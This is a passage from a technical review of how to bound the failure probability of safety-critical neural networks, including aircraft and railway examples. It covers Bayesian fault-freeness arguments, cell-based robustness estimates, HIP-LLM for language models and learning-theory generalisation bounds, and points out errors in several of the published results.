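Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of a fault in a simple and thoroughly verified component could credibly lie between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to get started. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. The other is to count how many such systems have been in use without ever failing in that way. Bertolino and Strigini had proposed similar counts of a company's earlier programs, and remarked that nobody was collecting the statistics.

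A long record without failures does not prove that a product has no faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by treating each product as a random draw from everything its development process could have produced. The unknown is the share of those possible products that are fault-free. Failure-free operation of earlier products is evidence that this share is high, but those products could also have faults that rarely cause failures.

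In one of their examples, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the products are fault-free. The doubt falls to 3.5% if ten earlier products have worked without failure, and to 0.8% if 50 have. To get these results, the assessor has to state seven numbers, including limits on how likely the process is to produce a faulty product that still passes its tests.

With fewer prior beliefs, the same method can give a strange result. In another example, ten failure-free products raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the worst-case prior allows for a process in which slightly less than 90% of the products are fault-free and the rest are reliable enough to pass. A clean record fits this process better than the alternatives, so the assessor becomes more inclined to believe that the products came from it.

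The number of products matters more than the length of their records. In a simplified version, where every faulty product fails on one demand in a thousand, the 5% doubt falls to 2.1% with ten products that have a million demands each, and to 0.05% with fifty products that have only 10,000 each. But Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, thinks a company is unlikely to have as many as 50 similar products. He suggests instead counting uses of one product in several similar settings, such as a shutdown system that serves both nuclear and chemical plants.

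These statistics are still needed when there is a formal proof. Zhao points out that the proof tool may contain errors and that the formal specification may not describe what the engineers wanted. In one experiment, a reversed sign in a formal specification went unnoticed during careful review and remained until testing.

### Applying the argument to networks

Zhao and colleagues compare developing a safety-critical network with developing aircraft software. In their 2020 framework, all the development activities aim to reduce the estimation and approximation errors to zero, and an assessor may have some confidence that they have succeeded. If they have, the failure probability equals the Bayes error.

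Three years later, Bensalem and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, wrote that failures of machine-learning models "are too easy to find" and that a possibly perfect model for a real-world application does not seem likely to exist. They still kept the aim of zero error, and extended it to the Bayes error. They think conventional software can be very highly reliable because engineers have specifications and requirements to work from. Networks lack these, and developers often use a network because nobody can program the function directly. A network for reading camera images therefore lacks both the simplicity and the written requirement that made a fault-free threshold check plausible.

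Errors on ordinary inputs show that a network fails in its intended use, but counterexamples that no camera would produce do not. The CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues tested was wrong on more than 16% of ordinary photographs, which rules out fault-freeness for that use without any verification. Strigini and Povyakalo note that even one failure reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. After a failure, engineers can fix a conventional program and make a new argument for the corrected version. Developers can retrain a network too, but they would need a reason to believe that the new one has no errors.

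The claim that the failure probability equals the Bayes error is slightly harder to refute, because it allows some failures. If the network in the sunlight example calls an ambiguous signal red and it turns out to be green, the claim can still be true. But the claim requires the network to choose a most probable label for practically every input that can occur. A wrong answer to a clear signal, such as "green" for a reading of 0.98, counts against it as it does against fault-freeness, so the objection that failures are too easy to find applies here too.

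It is also hard for a trained network to reach exactly zero. In the example, it would have to switch back to "red" at 0.97. An engineer who knew about the glare could write that number into a conventional program, but a network has to infer it from examples, and a switch at 0.9701 would leave an error of 0.0001. The exact position makes no difference only where the labels are evenly ambiguous, as between 0.48 and 0.52, or where no inputs occur.

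Even if the claim were true, it would lack the main advantage of fault-freeness. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability equals a Bayes error of 10⁻⁴. This belief guarantees a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9999ᵀ of surviving T demands, which is about 0.33 for 10,000 demands and continues to fall as T grows. With 90% confidence in fault-freeness, the guaranteed probability would stay at 0.9. The Bayes error also changes if ambiguous inputs become more common, so its value does not carry over to a new operational profile. In practice the assessor would have only an upper limit on the Bayes error, and the claim would become an ordinary confidence bound, Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ.

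Zhao and colleagues cite one research paper in support of their proposal, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on the training data. A global minimum is a setting of the weights that makes this loss as low as possible.

This is weak support, because the estimation error concerns new inputs and not the training data. The earlier railway example had 20 labelled readings and a true boundary at 0.5. The readings closest to the boundary are 0.475 and 0.525, so a network that switches anywhere between them labels all 20 correctly. Its failure probability could be anything from 0 to almost 0.025. A more flexible network could be right in a tiny interval around each of the 20 readings and wrong everywhere else, with a failure probability close to 1. All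 of these networks have the lowest possible number of training errors.

When labels are ambiguous, fitting the training data perfectly can make a network less accurate on new readings. Suppose readings in some range are red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time. The best classifier always outputs "red" there and is wrong 30% of the time. A network that reproduces every training label, and gives each new reading the label of its nearest training example, would output "green" about 30% of the time and be wrong on about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of new readings. Results about global minima also give no information about the approximation error, because they concern networks whose architecture is already fixed.

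Records of earlier products may be easier to get for networks than for conventional software. Zhao considers it infeasible to build many versions of a program just to evaluate the process, but developers can often train the same architecture 50 times with different random starting weights. However, all 50 networks would be trained on the same data, so gaps in that data could cause the same failures in all of them. The networks would probably also show some failures in testing, which would be evidence against fault-freeness. They could still help to justify a bound on the failure probability if the developers tested each one on enough labelled inputs to measure how often it fails.

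The fault-freeness argument may be more useful for a simple component that works alongside the network. Littlewood and Rushby consider a pair of components, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. One is complex and fails with probability p, and the other is simple and has a fault with probability r. The pair can fail only if the complex component fails and the simple one has a fault, so if p and r are known, the probability that both fail is at most p × r. Because assessors do not know these values exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked, Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for common causes. With p = 10⁻³, r = 10⁻² and an allowance of 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

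On a railway, the complex component could be a network that reads signals from camera images, and the simple one could be a trackside device that triggers the brakes at a red signal. The network's failure probability would then need to be no higher than 10⁻³, which is easier to support with evidence than a claim that the network has no faults. This works only if the simple component can detect the danger without relying on the network or its camera.

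## The view that robustness should be measured cell by cell and weighted by use

Under the direct argument, a single counterexample can disqualify a whole region, and most evidence from development is not numerical. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed a method that avoids both problems. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each, and weight the results by how often inputs fall there in use. They aimed partly to supply the prior knowledge that Bayesian reliability calculations need. Dong and colleagues later revised how the method handles images and tried it on two robots.

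### The four steps

Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the network mislabels an input from that cell. The failure probability, which both papers write as λ, is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

This is exact, because the cells cover the whole input space without overlapping. The hard part is estimating two numbers for every cell. Both papers use a challenge from Siemens Mobility to explain how to do this. In the challenge, a network classifies points in a unit square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

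Each cell should be small enough for all its inputs to have the same true label. The researchers measured the smallest distance between data points with different labels, 0.004013, and chose square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

Zhao and colleagues estimate each cell's weight, Opᵢ, using kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve over every recorded input and averages the curves into one smooth surface. A cell's weight is the height of the surface at its centre multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016. The recorded inputs need no labels, but they must be a random sample from the intended use. Zhao and colleagues admit that they may not be, since developers often collect similar numbers of inputs from each class.

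**Estimating the error rates.** To count errors in a cell, one must first know its true label. The method treats three kinds of cell differently:

- If a cell contains data points that all have the same label, the cell takes that label.
- If it contains data points with different labels, the researchers set its error rate to 1.
- If it is empty, they draw random inputs from it, run the network on them, and take the network's most frequent answer as the true label.

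In every case except the second, they draw inputs uniformly at random from the cell and count how many the network gives a different label from the cell's. If 30 out of 1,000 differ, the estimate of λᵢ is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.005. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the whole square takes about 42 minutes.

**Combining the estimates.** The estimate of λ is the sum of the estimated weights times the estimated error rates. Its variance is

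V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ])

and the upper limit with 97.5% confidence is E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ].

The variance formula assumes that all the estimates are independent, which Zhao and colleagues say is hard to justify. Suppose the network is always wrong in 250 cells, each with an estimated weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of 10%, so the estimate of λ is 0.005. If the errors in the weights are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard error of that estimate is about 0.00003. If they all rise and fall together, it is 0.0005, about 16 times as large. In the Siemens example, each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so the weights of neighbouring cells come from almost the same data and their errors must rise and fall together.

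### Using proofs inside a cell

Sampling can miss rare errors, and a proof can rule them out in part of a cell. If the network is proved right in a share sᵢ of the cell, then

λᵢ ≤ 1 − sᵢ

(Dong and colleagues repeat the 2021 paper's mistake of leaving out the "one minus".) An assessor could estimate λᵢ more precisely by sampling only the unproved part of the cell. If the proof covers 90% of the cell and the network is wrong on 2% of random inputs from the rest, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. With 1,000 samples, its standard error is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0014 when sampling from the whole cell.

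Some verifiers produce the partial results that cell-by-cell measurement needs. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) concerns VeRAPAk, a tool that keeps splitting a box of inputs until it has classified every piece as safe or unsafe or time runs out. The safe pieces add up to sᵢ. An unsafe piece contains at least one counterexample, but the network may be right almost everywhere else in it, so its size does not give a lower limit on λᵢ. The certainly unsafe regions that Li and colleagues look for would give one.

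The limit 1 − sᵢ assumes that all inputs in the cell are equally likely. If most real inputs fell in the unproved tenth, the error rate could be close to 1. The limit is also weak for images, because in thousands of dimensions a proved region only slightly narrower than its cell fills almost none of the cell's volume.

Neither paper used proofs in its main results, and Dong and colleagues cite the amount of computation needed to verify every region. They tried a verifier called AI2 on a region around one image for each of four networks, and it could not prove any of the four robust. An attack program found a counterexample well inside one of these regions, so no proof was possible there, but it found none in the other three.

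For those three regions, a sampling method called multilevel splitting estimated error rates between about 10⁻²² and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. It finds a score that a tenth of random inputs exceed, then samples from the inputs above that score to find a higher one that a tenth of them exceed, and repeats. After 18 levels it reaches a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ without needing 10¹⁸ samples. But each level starts from the inputs that scored highest at the previous level, so the method can miss a small, separate pocket of errors that a proof could not miss.

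### Limits below the observed error

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points, two synthetic point sets called DS-1 and DS-2, and two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs).

| Data | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of λ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| DS-1 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
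| DS-2 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | – |

In the first three rows, the upper limit is lower than the error rate on the test data. For DS-1, the limit is only about a tenth of the error rate. Chance could explain such gaps only if the test sets were very small. With 500 test points, an error rate of 0.0180 means nine errors, and a network with a failure probability of 0.0049 would make nine or more errors on only about one in a thousand test sets of that size.

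The upper limits are also suspiciously close to the estimates. Each equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, although the formula requires the square root of the variance. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, or the limits are wrong. If the limits are wrong, the correct ones are about 0.0088, 0.0156 and 0.0080, and only the limit for DS-2 reaches the test error.

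DS-1's operational profile is nearly uniform, so weighting the cells hardly changes the average. The problem must therefore be that the error rates inside the cells are too low.

### Empty cells

The most likely cause is the vote that decides the true label of an empty cell. In the earlier railway signal example, colours run from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the true boundary between red and green is at 0.5. The network switches from "red" to "green" at 0.527, and the assessor uses 100 cells of width 0.01.

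| Cell | Weight | True error rate | Estimate, with a labelled point | Estimate, if empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| the other 97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

In the first two cells the network always answers "red", so red wins the vote, and the method treats red as the true label and counts no errors. In the third cell the network answers "red" 70% of the time, so red wins again, and the method counts the 30% of correct answers as errors. The final estimate is one ninth of the true value.

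Apart from sampling noise, the vote cannot make an estimate too high. It picks the label the network gives most often in the cell, so any other label would produce at least as many errors. Mistakes in different cells therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. With two labels, this means the network is right more than half the time, so the vote is correct. With ten labels, a network that gives the true label 20% of the time and one wrong label 60% of the time still beats random guessing but loses the vote. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are "failure regions" where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. But these regions contribute most to the failure probability, and the vote hides them by treating the network's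 wrong label as the true one.

A robustness proof does not help in an empty cell. If a verifier proved that the network answers "red" everywhere between 0.50 and 0.51, the method would record an error rate of zero.

Many cells are likely to be empty. In the Siemens example, filling every cell would take at least 62,500 data points, and more than 700,000 on average if each point were equally likely to fall in any cell. Dong and colleagues expect most of the empty cells to stay empty forever. Errors also tend to occur in cells with no training data. The Siemens network was wrong on 0.05% of its training points, compared with 1.8% of the test points.

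The cautious alternative is to count every empty cell as wrong, as the direct argument does with inputs outside the verified regions. With 100 cells and 20 labelled signals, at least 80 cells are empty, so the estimate under uniform use is at least 0.80. With the vote, the estimate could be close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on how the assessor treats cells without evidence.

The bell curves could also lower the estimate for the Siemens points in two ways. Wide curves flatten the profile, so if inputs are concentrated near the boundary, where most errors occur, the weights there will be too small. The curves also extend beyond the square. If the data were spread evenly, about 29% of the probability would lie outside it, and the weights would need rescaling to add up to 1. Neither effect is likely to explain DS-1, where the test error is ten times the estimate.

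### How the researchers explain the gap

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of the networks for the two-dimensional data, not to a mistake. They argue that these networks are so robust that the average error over cells is lower than the test error, and that the estimate is a "middle point" reflecting both robustness and use. For images, where networks are less robust, the average error over cells is higher than the test error.

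This explanation doesn't work, because the estimate and the test error are both supposed to measure the failure probability. If the test points are a random sample of the inputs that occur in use, their error rate estimates that probability directly, however robust the network is. If they are not, the test error may be misleading, but the researchers also need data that represent use to estimate the weights.

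Both papers also propose the informal equation

reliability = generalisability × robustness

where generalisability concerns new data points and robustness concerns the inputs around them. Taken literally, this counts some failures twice. Suppose a network is right on 98% of new inputs, and on 95% of slightly altered versions of them. The equation gives a reliability of about 93%, but the chance of a right answer on the next input is still 98%. If small alterations do happen in use, a random sample from use already includes them.

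The upper limit for the Siemens points can't be used directly as a partial prior, Pr(pfd ≤ 0.0049) = 0.975, because the 97.5% covers only the estimation error, and only if the method's six assumptions hold. An assessor with a 20% doubt about the assumptions would have to add that to the 2.5% and could justify only 77.5% confidence in the limit. After seeing a test error of 0.0180, the assessor should have far more than 20% doubt.

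### Workarounds for images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can test every cell for images. In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to turn an image into a few numbers and back. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this smaller "latent" space into cells. They tested only the cells with the highest weights. Testing 170,000 cells for MNIST took about 20 hours of computation, and testing 23,000 for CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours.

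This leaves out the rest of the latent space. The researchers suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use, and counting the others as wrong. The estimate could then never fall below 0.01, far above a requirement such as 10⁻⁴. Even 99% would be hard to reach, because if the compressed images followed the standard bell curve that this kind of autoencoder aims for, the 170,000 most probable cells with sides of 0.1 would cover only about a millionth of use.

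For images, Dong and colleagues draw a random sample of the recorded images instead of dividing the space into cells. They measure the error rate in a small region around each sampled image, then average the rates, weighted by the density of use in the latent space. Each region takes the label of its recorded image, so no region is empty and no label has to be decided by vote. But the method gives no information about inputs outside these regions.

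They compared ordinary networks with networks that had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

| Network | Test error | Revised estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The ordinary MNIST network has the same training and test errors as the one in the 2021 paper, where the estimate was 0.0365. The revised estimate is 77 times lower than that and 50 times lower than the test error. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary network makes about half as many errors on test images as the other, but its estimated failure probability is more than three times as high.

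The weights may explain much of the MNIST result. The sampled regions surround recorded images, so common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample. Weighting them again by density counts use twice. For example, suppose 80% of inputs fall in one cell, where the error rate is 1%, and 20% fall in another of the same size, where it is 10%. The failure probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. With the extra weights, the estimate is

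(0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.10) / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.015

A plain average over the sampled regions would have been correct. Dong and colleagues report that average, but as the result for a uniform profile. For MNIST, it was much higher than their weighted estimate.

The sample may also include training images. It contained 70,000 regions for MNIST, the size of the full dataset, and 60,000 of the dataset's images are for training. A proof around a training image is still valid, but if the network has learned to classify correctly near its training images, the average error rate over those regions is a poor guide to its error rate on new images.

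The estimate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is probably too high, for another reason. The researchers reconstruct each image from its compressed form and randomly change its colour values. In the revised experiments, a value could change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with two steps in the verification test by Ladner and colleagues. A working camera would rarely produce images with such heavy random noise, so a network's errors on them need not affect its failure probability in use.

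### Robots and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues also used the method in a safety case for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks. Its network recognises six kinds of object, including pipes and gas tanks. They traced how a wrong label could make the vehicle navigate erratically and come too close to the equipment. They then drew a fault tree to connect the failure probabilities of components to that of the whole system. They wanted to base the safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but such data may not be available. The case study therefore has no required failure probability to compare with the estimate.

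Adversarial training lowered the underwater network's estimated failure probability, but it also lowered the network's average precision on test images (maximum 1) from 0.917 to 0.854. On a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, average precision fell much further, from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs it fell from 0.990 to 0.520. The researchers found that the training could make the vehicle's network less reliable. The method's estimates can therefore reflect a large loss of accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 results show that they do not always do so.

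The last case is CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. It has only 11 inputs, so plain random sampling is practical, and the method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling technique for small disturbances around known patients, but it doesn't test how the method would label empty cells.

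### Language models

Later work kept the weighted sum but replaced the cells with kinds of task. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues divide the use of a language model into domains such as coding and reasoning, then subdivide each domain. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates the success rate for each kind of task from benchmark questions with known answers and weights it by how often that kind comes up. It does not use robustness proofs or votes by the model on its own answers.

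The weights can greatly change a model's estimated failure probability. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. If the second kind of question makes up 10% of use, GPT-4o's failure probability is about 0.13, but at 90% of use it is about 0.41. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change raises it only from about 0.11 to 0.15. These weights are hypothetical. In the main experiments, the researchers set the weights by the size of each benchmark, which they say is not suitable for real deployments.

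HIP-LLM also needs a prior, and like conservative Bayesian inference it allows many at once. The assessor gives ranges for the numbers that define the prior and gets a range of results. These ranges can fail to match what the assessor believes. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest a ≥ 8 and b ≤ 4, among other limits, where the expected rate is a/(a + b). But a = 8 and b = 4 gives 0.67, so the ranges include priors that the assessor would reject.

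The comparison with other methods also contains an error. In two of the tests with large samples, the reported medians for HIP-LLM lie below its 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results cannot show how accurate the method is.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply HIP-LLM to a system in which three language models read web pages about chemicals and vote on which official hazard statements apply. They judge each answer against the European Chemicals Agency's record rather than by whether the models agree, which avoids the main weakness of the cell method. The failure probability of the vote was between 0.036 and 0.062, compared with 0.0005 to 0.036 for the best model alone. The calculation for the vote is deliberately pessimistic, but a range fitted directly to the voted answers, 0.012 to 0.050, was not clearly better than the best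 model's either.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested only nine substances, but gave each one to every model ten times, which produced 267 valid answers. Repeated runs on one substance, like random samples around one labelled image, add little information about other inputs. When they counted substances instead of answers, the range for the best model widened to 0.004 to 0.335, and they could no longer tell whether the model was more reliable than the vote.

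## The view that learning theory should supply the bound

A network usually makes more errors on new inputs than on the data used to train it, and learning theorists try to prove how large this gap can be. Such a theorem is a generalisation bound. Most have the form

Pr(true error ≤ training error + extra term) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the random choice of training data, and δ is a small number such as 0.05. Under 0-1 loss, the true error is the failure probability, provided the training data are an independent random sample from the intended use. The assessor then needs no formula for the operational profile, because the training data stand in for it. Zhao and colleagues point to theorems of this kind as another source of partial priors.

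A bound is vacuous if it is no better than chance or exceeds 1. Many bounds for neural networks are vacuous, so the size of the extra term matters as much as the proof.

### Algorithmic robustness

The theorem closest to robustness verification comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide all possible labelled inputs into K cells before seeing the training data. Suppose the network's loss at a training point never differs by more than v from its loss anywhere else in the same cell. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

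|true error − training error| ≤ v + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training points, and M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 under 0-1 loss.

The first term covers differences within cells, and the second covers differences between them, because the share of training points in a cell only estimates how often inputs fall there in use. One can bound all these sampling errors together by considering all 2ᴷ possible sets of cells. For any one set, the chance that its share of the training points exceeds its true probability by λ/2 or more is at most exp(−Nλ²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one set is therefore at most 2ᴷ exp(−Nλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root.

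The table shows how many training points this term requires when δ = 0.05, first for the 62,500 cells of the Siemens example and then for only 20 cells.

| Size of the second term | Training points, 62,500 cells | Training points, 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,650 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 million | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 870 million | 340,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 trillion | 3.4 billion |

These figures assume that every cell has a single true label. If both labels can occur in a cell, that cell has to count as two, and with 62,500 cells it would take about 173,300 points to bring the term below 1.

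Under 0-1 loss, v can only be 0 or 1. It is 1 if any cell contains both a training point that the network gets right and another input that it gets wrong. This condition is strict, but the theorem would be false without v. For example, a lookup table that gives the correct label for every training image and a wrong label for everything else has a training error of 0 and a true error of practically 1. Since v is also 1, the theorem correctly gives no assurance.

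Xu and Mannor also prove a version that lets some training points break the condition and adds their share to the bound. A training point satisfies the condition if the network gives the same answer everywhere within some distance of it and the cells are no wider than that distance. A robustness verifier can prove that the answer stays the same within that distance. If it did so for 96% of the training points, the bound would be the training error plus 0.04 plus the square-root term. This bound resembles the direct argument, but the assessor doesn't have to calculate the uncovered share under an operational profile. The regions don't each need a single true label either, because inputs with different labels belong to different cells.

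The difficulty is the number of cells. For CIFAR-10 images and a distance of 2/255, the range of each of the 3,072 colour values must be divided into 128 intervals. This gives 128³⁰⁷² cells, a number with more than 6,000 digits, and about as many training images are required.

### Refinements that use the data

Most of those cells will never contain an image. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replace the square-root term with one that depends mainly on T, the number of cells that contain training points:

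(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ) / N) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / N

The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. If 100,000 training points fell into only 100 of the 62,500 cells, the term would be 0.32 instead of 0.93.

The new bound is not always tighter, though. In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues reduced each image to three numbers by a random projection and divided the results into 100 cells. Fewer than 30 cells contained any of about 60,000 training images, and they conclude that their bound is significantly tighter than the older one. But their comparison counts cells and leaves out the logarithm and the constants. When these are included, with 29 occupied cells and δ = 0.05, the new term is 0.16 and the old one is 0.049. The new term would be smaller only if the images occupied at most two cells.

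Such coarse cells also contain very different images, so v would almost certainly be 1. With the 128³⁰⁷² fine cells, the logarithm is too large. The new term would be about 1.9 even if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fell into a single cell.

In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) instead replace v, the largest variation in any cell, with an average over cells, weighted by the number of training points in each. A cell where the loss is constant then adds nothing, and a single cell with large variation no longer makes the whole bound large. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs, using 10,000 cells. The bounds were still between 1.33 and 1.53, because nearly every cell contained some variation.

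Two other versions, which use average instead of worst-case behaviour inside each cell, gave 0.55 to 0.92 and 0.44 to 0.63. The networks' test errors were between 0.16 and 0.30. Nobody can calculate the average behaviour in a cell exactly, so Than and colleagues estimated it from 50,000 labelled validation images. An assessor who has those images can get a more accurate answer by counting the network's errors on them.

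### A bound without a robustness term

The later paper *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) drops the robustness term. Its bound is the training error plus a quantity that depends only on the number of training points and how they are spread over the cells. For 30 ImageNet networks, Than and Phan report bounds of 30% to 56% with 95% confidence, compared with test errors of 12% to 30%. They say these are the first such results for unmodified networks of this size.

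The lookup table shows that the theorem behind these figures is false. Than and Phan allow the model to depend on the training data in any way, so the theorem applies to a lookup table of the ImageNet training images. That table has a training error of 0, so the theorem would cap its true error at 26% to 37%, depending on the choice of cells, but its true error is nearly 100%.

The mistake appears to be in the step that Than and Phan describe as their key novelty, where they treat the trained model as fixed and the training data as a fresh random sample. The developers chose this model because it fits these data, so once the model is known, the data are no longer typical of the inputs it will receive.

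Their results also show that the bound depends little on the network. For each of their three ways of choosing cells, the bound exceeds every network's training error by the same amount, which is 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points. (In nine rows of the printed results, the figures for two of these choices belong to a different network of the same family.) The network with the lowest training error therefore has the lowest bound, 30.0%, although its test error is 20.3%. Another network has a test error of only 11.8% but a bound of 32.1%.

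The values reported for this bound are well below the error rate of random guessing, so they would be informative if the theorem were true. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists the bound as vacuous, but that is the wrong objection.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory takes a different approach to the lookup table. It adds a penalty for how far the training data have moved the network's weights from where they might have been without those data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The calculation has five steps:

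1. Before training, choose a probability distribution P over all possible settings of the weights. For example, each weight could have a bell curve of width σ around its starting value.
2. After training, choose a second distribution Q, such as the same bell curves centred on the trained weights.
3. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from P. For these bell curves, it is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, divided by 2σ².
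4. Draw networks at random from Q and average their errors on the training data.
5. Add the penalty.

In the form that Bazinet and colleagues give, the result under 0-1 loss is

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a network has a million weights and training moves each by 0.1σ. Then KL(Q‖P) = 1,000,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 5,000. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.20. Doubling σ reduces the divergence to 1,250 and the penalty to 0.10, but it also adds more noise to the weights, which increases the training error.

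That increase can be large. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 67%. The best PAC-Bayes results therefore come from networks trained to tolerate noise.

What PAC-Bayes researchers call the prior P and the posterior Q are distributions over weights. They don't describe an assessor's beliefs about the failure probability, and the theorem holds for any P chosen independently of the data, even one that nobody finds plausible.

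The bound also applies to an average over networks, but a product normally contains one fixed network. If the developers draw one network from Q and keep it, Markov's inequality gives a weaker guarantee. With an average true error of at most 0.023, the chance of drawing a network whose error is 0.23 or more is at most 10%. A system that drew a new network for every input would have the average error as its failure probability, but it could give different answers to the same image.

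Learning theory can also cover robustness. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a thesis written with Airbus, uses it to bound the average error of a vote among classifiers when their inputs are randomly disturbed. A robustness proof covers the worst disturbance within some distance, but the average is more relevant to a failure probability, provided that each disturbance is as likely in the calculation as in service.

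### Bounds for the deployed network

Two recent methods bound the error of a fixed, unmodified network. Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model whose error is easier to bound. The deployed network can be wrong only if the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two probabilities. Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but not their labels.

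Sample compression is one way to obtain a suitable simpler model. It trains on only a small part of the data and uses the rest as a kind of test. If 500 of 50,000 images were enough to reproduce the model and it made no errors on the other 49,500, a sample compression theorem would limit its true error to about 0.17 with δ = 0.05. The bound is this large mostly because the 500 images could be chosen freely.

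Göring and colleagues divide the training data into five parts and retrain the network with one part left out. They then use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the training images that look most similar to the network's last hidden layer. For a CIFAR-10 network, they report three rates:

- The nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong on 5.7% of the images left out.
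- It disagreed with the retrained network on 1.8%.
- The retrained and deployed networks disagreed on 1.2% of a separate set of images.

The deployed network can be wrong only when at least one of these things happens. Their rates add up to 8.7%, and allowing for chance raises the bound to 12.4%. The test error was 4.3%.

The nearest-neighbour classifier helps explain why a network generalises, but the bound doesn't depend on it. The retrained network was not trained on the images left out, so the developers could measure its error rate on them directly. That error rate cannot exceed the sum of the first two rates.

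### The best values so far

Göring and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones. The table gives a selection, including the best for each dataset.

| Data | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random networks, PAC-Bayes (2017) | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | random networks, PAC-Bayes (2021) | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | deployed network, retraining method (2026) | 0.6% | 2.6% |
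| CIFAR-10 | deployed network, simpler second model (2026) | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | deployed network, retraining method (2026) | 4.3% | 12.4% |
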